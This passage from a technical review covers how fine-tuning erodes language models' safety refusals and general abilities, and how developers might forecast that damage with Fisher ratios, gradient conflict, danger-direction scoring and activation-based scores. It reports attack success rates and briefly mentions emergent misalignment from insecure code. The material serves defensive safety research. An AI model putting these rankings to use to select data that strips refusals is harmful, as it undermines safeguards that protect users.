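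| Model | Correlation of update size with forgetting | Correlation of Fisher alignment ratio with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The size of an update can be a misleading guide to the damage it does. When the researchers taught the 4B model a small set of invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning produced a squared change of 28 and lowered the model's score on the general tests by 39 percentage points. One version of MIXSD produced a squared change of 69 but lowered the score by only 5 points. The Fisher ratios were 0.99 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.65 for MIXSD, so the ordinary update was about as concentrated in sensitive weights as a random update would be, while the MIXSD update was less concentrated in them.

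These correlations are probably higher because the Fisher scores were computed on questions from the same five tests used to measure forgetting. The 40 or so models of each size also include several checkpoints from the same runs, so they are far from independent. Much of the correlation could also come from differences between training methods, since ordinary fine-tuning tended to produce both a higher ratio and more forgetting, perhaps for a common reason.

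In the Fisher theory, damage depends on both the size and the direction of the update. Multiplying the ratio R by the squared size of the update gives a quantity proportional to the theory's estimate of damage, ½ΔᵀFΔ. Across the twelve finished models of each size listed in *MIXSD*, this product correlates with forgetting at only about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, from the smallest model size to the largest. R alone correlates at about 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The product probably does worse than R at the two larger sizes because the self-guided method made very large updates there that did only moderate damage. Those updates are well outside the range in which a local formula should work. The overlap score may have the same problem, because it also grows with the size of the update.

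Like the overlap score, the ratio can only diagnose damage after fine-tuning, because it requires the finished weight change. *MIXSD* also includes a measure that might forecast damage from just the data and the original model, which is how low a probability the model assigns to the training answers. For the invented facts and the factual questions, between 20% and 42% of the tokens in the fixed answers had a probability below 0.034% under the original models. The share was much lower for the MIXSD answers, which usually caused far less forgetting. Fraser and colleagues found a similar pattern for safety.

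Improbable answers don't always cause more forgetting, though. In the 1.7B model, one version of the method cut the share of very improbable tokens from 33% to 13%, but average accuracy on the general tests fell from the original model's 56.5% to 8.6%, lower than the 14.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training the layers that changed most

Abbes and colleagues used update magnitude to come closer to a forecast. They fine-tuned a model on one task and ranked its layers by how much they changed. They then trained only the six most-changed or the six least-changed layers, first on the same task and then on a second one. The forgetting ratio is the model's perplexity on the first task after training on the second, divided by its perplexity on the first task before that training, so a ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled.

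In transformers, the ratio averaged 3.24 for the most-changed layers and 2.33 for the least-changed ones. In Mamba-style models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that the most-changed layers of a transformer are close together near the end, so the second task overwrites the first task's changes there, whereas the changes in Mamba-style models are more spread out.

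The average for transformers depends heavily on the smallest model:

| Transformer | Most-changed layers | Least-changed layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6.83 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.86 | 2.57 |

The most-changed layers had a higher forgetting ratio in all five models, but the difference was modest in the four larger transformers. Models also learned the first task better with those layers, so they had more first-task performance to lose. Multiplying each model's average starting perplexity by its average forgetting ratio gives a rough estimate of its final perplexity on the first task. For the four larger transformers, this estimate averages about 4.6 with the most-changed layers and 4.5 with the least-changed ones, so by this measure the choice of layers made almost no difference to how well those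 models could still do the first task.

The Mamba-style average also combines very different results. Mamba-370M forgot about twice as much when training used its most-changed layers (2.93 against 1.48), while Mamba-2.8B forgot less (2.68 against 3.45). A developer therefore can't tell from the architecture alone which layers are safe to train in a particular model.

Abbes and colleagues also compared these choices with EWC, which trains every layer under a Fisher penalty. EWC caused the least forgetting in the two Mamba models they tested. For Mamba-790M, the median ratio was 1.45, compared with 1.68 for training only the least-changed layers. In Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B, training only the least-changed layers worked better than EWC.

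The experiment's results don't transfer directly to refusals. Both tasks trained the same six layers, so the second was bound to interfere with the first. Alignment training usually changes every layer, and a customer's training run may change any of them. A closer test would rank an aligned model's layers by their alignment delta, fine-tune only the top few or the bottom few on harmless data, and count the refusals lost in each case.

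The experiment also can't show whether ablation forecasts forgetting, because Abbes and colleagues measured forgetting only on the first fine-tuning task, while ablation tested abilities from pretraining. They recommend keeping new training away from the early layers that transformers depend on most. But training a transformer's least-changed layers, which tend to be the ones it depends on most, caused less forgetting of the first task.

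### Does gradient conflict predict the loss of refusals?

A developer can use gradients to forecast damage, because they can be computed for each training example before the first step. If an example's gradient points the same way as the gradient of openly harmful data, training on that example should push the model in a similarly harmful direction. Researchers call this gradient conflict, because training on the example would make the model less safe.

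Guo and colleagues tested whether removing the conflicting examples would keep a model safe. They used two published methods to rank Alpaca's harmless examples, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least conflicting ones. The first method compares each example's gradient with that of harmful data, while the second looks for harmless examples that are outliers. The table gives the attack success rates, with random examples for comparison:

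| Model | Before | Random 100 | Least conflicting, first method | Least conflicting, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the least conflicting examples prevented 14% to 35% of the damage in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the chosen examples did more damage than random ones. The attack success rate was always at least 52%, so a developer who relied on either ranking would still have lost most of the model's refusals.

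Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. That conclusion depends on how well the two methods rank the examples. If a method often labels harmful examples as safe, its "least conflicting" set will do damage even if conflict is the only cause. The training was also severe enough that 100 random examples removed most refusals, so the choice of data could make less difference.

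### Scoring examples against a danger direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a gradient forecast that uses weight deltas as reference points. They first made two task vectors from the aligned model. The danger direction is the weight change from fine-tuning on about 3,000 unsafe answers, and the safety direction is the change from further DPO training on safety preferences. The model became steadily less safe as its weights were moved along the danger direction, and steadily safer as they were moved along the safety direction.

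In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, training on 5,000 harmless examples moved the weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, most of the movement happened early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 after the movement had slowed. A developer who monitored the movement during training might therefore get some warning before the worst of the damage.

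The movement may not be specific to danger, though. The harmless training and the training that produced the danger direction both used supervised fine-tuning, whereas the safety direction came from DPO. Ponkshe and colleagues found that different kinds of fine-tuning tend to share directions, so some of the movement may reflect the shared training method. A useful control would track movement along a third direction, produced by supervised fine-tuning on safe answers.

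To score a single example before training, Wang and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. They compute the weight change that one gradient step on the example would produce.
2. For each weight matrix, they take the cosine similarity of that change with the danger direction and subtract its cosine similarity with the safety direction.
3. They add up the differences over all the matrices.

By a first-order estimate, an example's gradient step points toward the danger-trained model if that model gives the example's answer a higher probability than the starting model does. A high score therefore marks answers that the danger-trained model is comparatively likely to give. A developer might get a similar ranking by comparing the two models' losses on each example, without computing projections.

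They tested the scores by making five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest risk to the lowest, and fine-tuning a separate model on each group. The table shows the attack success rates when the danger direction came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset:

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
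| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

This is the best evidence that a developer can forecast the loss of refusals from harmless-looking data. The rate fell at every step in five of the six rows, and again in five of six when the researchers made the danger direction from another dataset, Aegis. The lowest-risk groups did very little damage, unlike the least conflicting examples in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

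Better ranking may explain part of that contrast. Wang and colleagues also tested the second method that Guo and colleagues used and a close relative of the first. With either method, the attack success rate was on average less than 7 points higher for the highest-risk group than for the lowest-risk group, and in several cases the lowest-risk group did more harm. The training also differed, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which did much less damage than full fine-tuning in the other experiment. Repeating the full fine-tuning on the examples that the new score rates as safest could separate the two explanations.

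A much simpler forecast used an existing reward model, which judges the safety of an answer from its text alone. It produced an average gap of 43.8 points between the highest- and lowest-risk groups, close to the new score's 44.5 with the Aegis direction but well below its 55.3 with BeaverTails. The reward model was much worse at ordering the groups in between, and got the whole order right in only one of six cases. Still, its success at the extremes suggests that some of the riskiest "harmless" examples contain visibly unsafe text.

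The gap depended heavily on how the score was designed. In Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, it was 68.7 points with the full score, 64.5 with the danger direction alone and 20.9 with the safety direction alone. The delta from safety training therefore predicted damage much less well than the delta from harmful training. This safety direction came from extra training on an already aligned model, so the original alignment delta might perform differently. Without scaling each matrix's weight change to the same length, the gap fell to 12.5, because examples with short answers tended to get high scores.

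The method also requires some trial training. The researchers compute gradients at weights where small changes affect safety especially strongly. To find such points, they test models partway along the safety direction and checkpoints from a fine-tuning run. When they used a less sensitive starting point, the gap fell from 68.7 to 37.3 points.

Developers may be able to reuse the scores instead of recomputing them for each model or training method. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also put the five groups in the right order for Llama-3.1 8B and for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores from LoRA gradients worked for full fine-tuning too. But the transfer was imperfect, since the lowest-risk group still produced an attack success rate of 28% in Llama.

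Since Qwen and Llama have entirely different weights, this transfer suggests that the score mostly reflects something about the examples. It can therefore be a good forecast without showing which weights produce refusals. It also ranks examples only by relative risk. The highest-risk group of Dolly examples led to a rate of 80% in one model and 45% in another, so a developer can't predict from the score alone how unsafe a particular run will be.

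Gradients may also help forecast broader misbehavior. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. The gradients of the code examples aligned with those of the later harmful behavior, and the highest AUC was 0.865. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Forecasts can also use activations instead of weights or gradients. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts the model's activations along a direction associated with compliance. The researchers fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, and report that the scores identified both high-risk and low-risk data. A score based on weight changes would have to outperform methods like this to justify the extra work.

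### How the four scores compare as forecasts

None of these studies computed all four scores for the same set of runs, so the scores can't be ranked directly from this evidence. The gradient result in the table below comes from scoring training examples, and the freezing experiments did not test whether gradient scores for weights, such as SNIP and ESI, can forecast which runs will damage the behavior.

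| Score | What it needs | Best direct test: loss of alignment | Best direct test: general forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update magnitude | The weights before and after the run | No direct test found | *MIXSD*: correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 with forgetting in three model sizes |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients for the new examples, plus reference directions from harmful and safe training | Wang and colleagues: attack success rates of 30–80% after training on the highest-risk examples and 0.2–4.7% after the lowest-risk ones | No direct test found |
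| Fisher information | Examples of the behavior to be protected, plus the weights before and after the run | Springer and colleagues: rough separation of harmful from harmless datasets under full fine-tuning, with one clear miss, and no clear relation under LoRA | *MIXSD*: correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for the Fisher alignment ratio |
| Ablation | The aligned model and test prompts | No direct test found | No direct test found |
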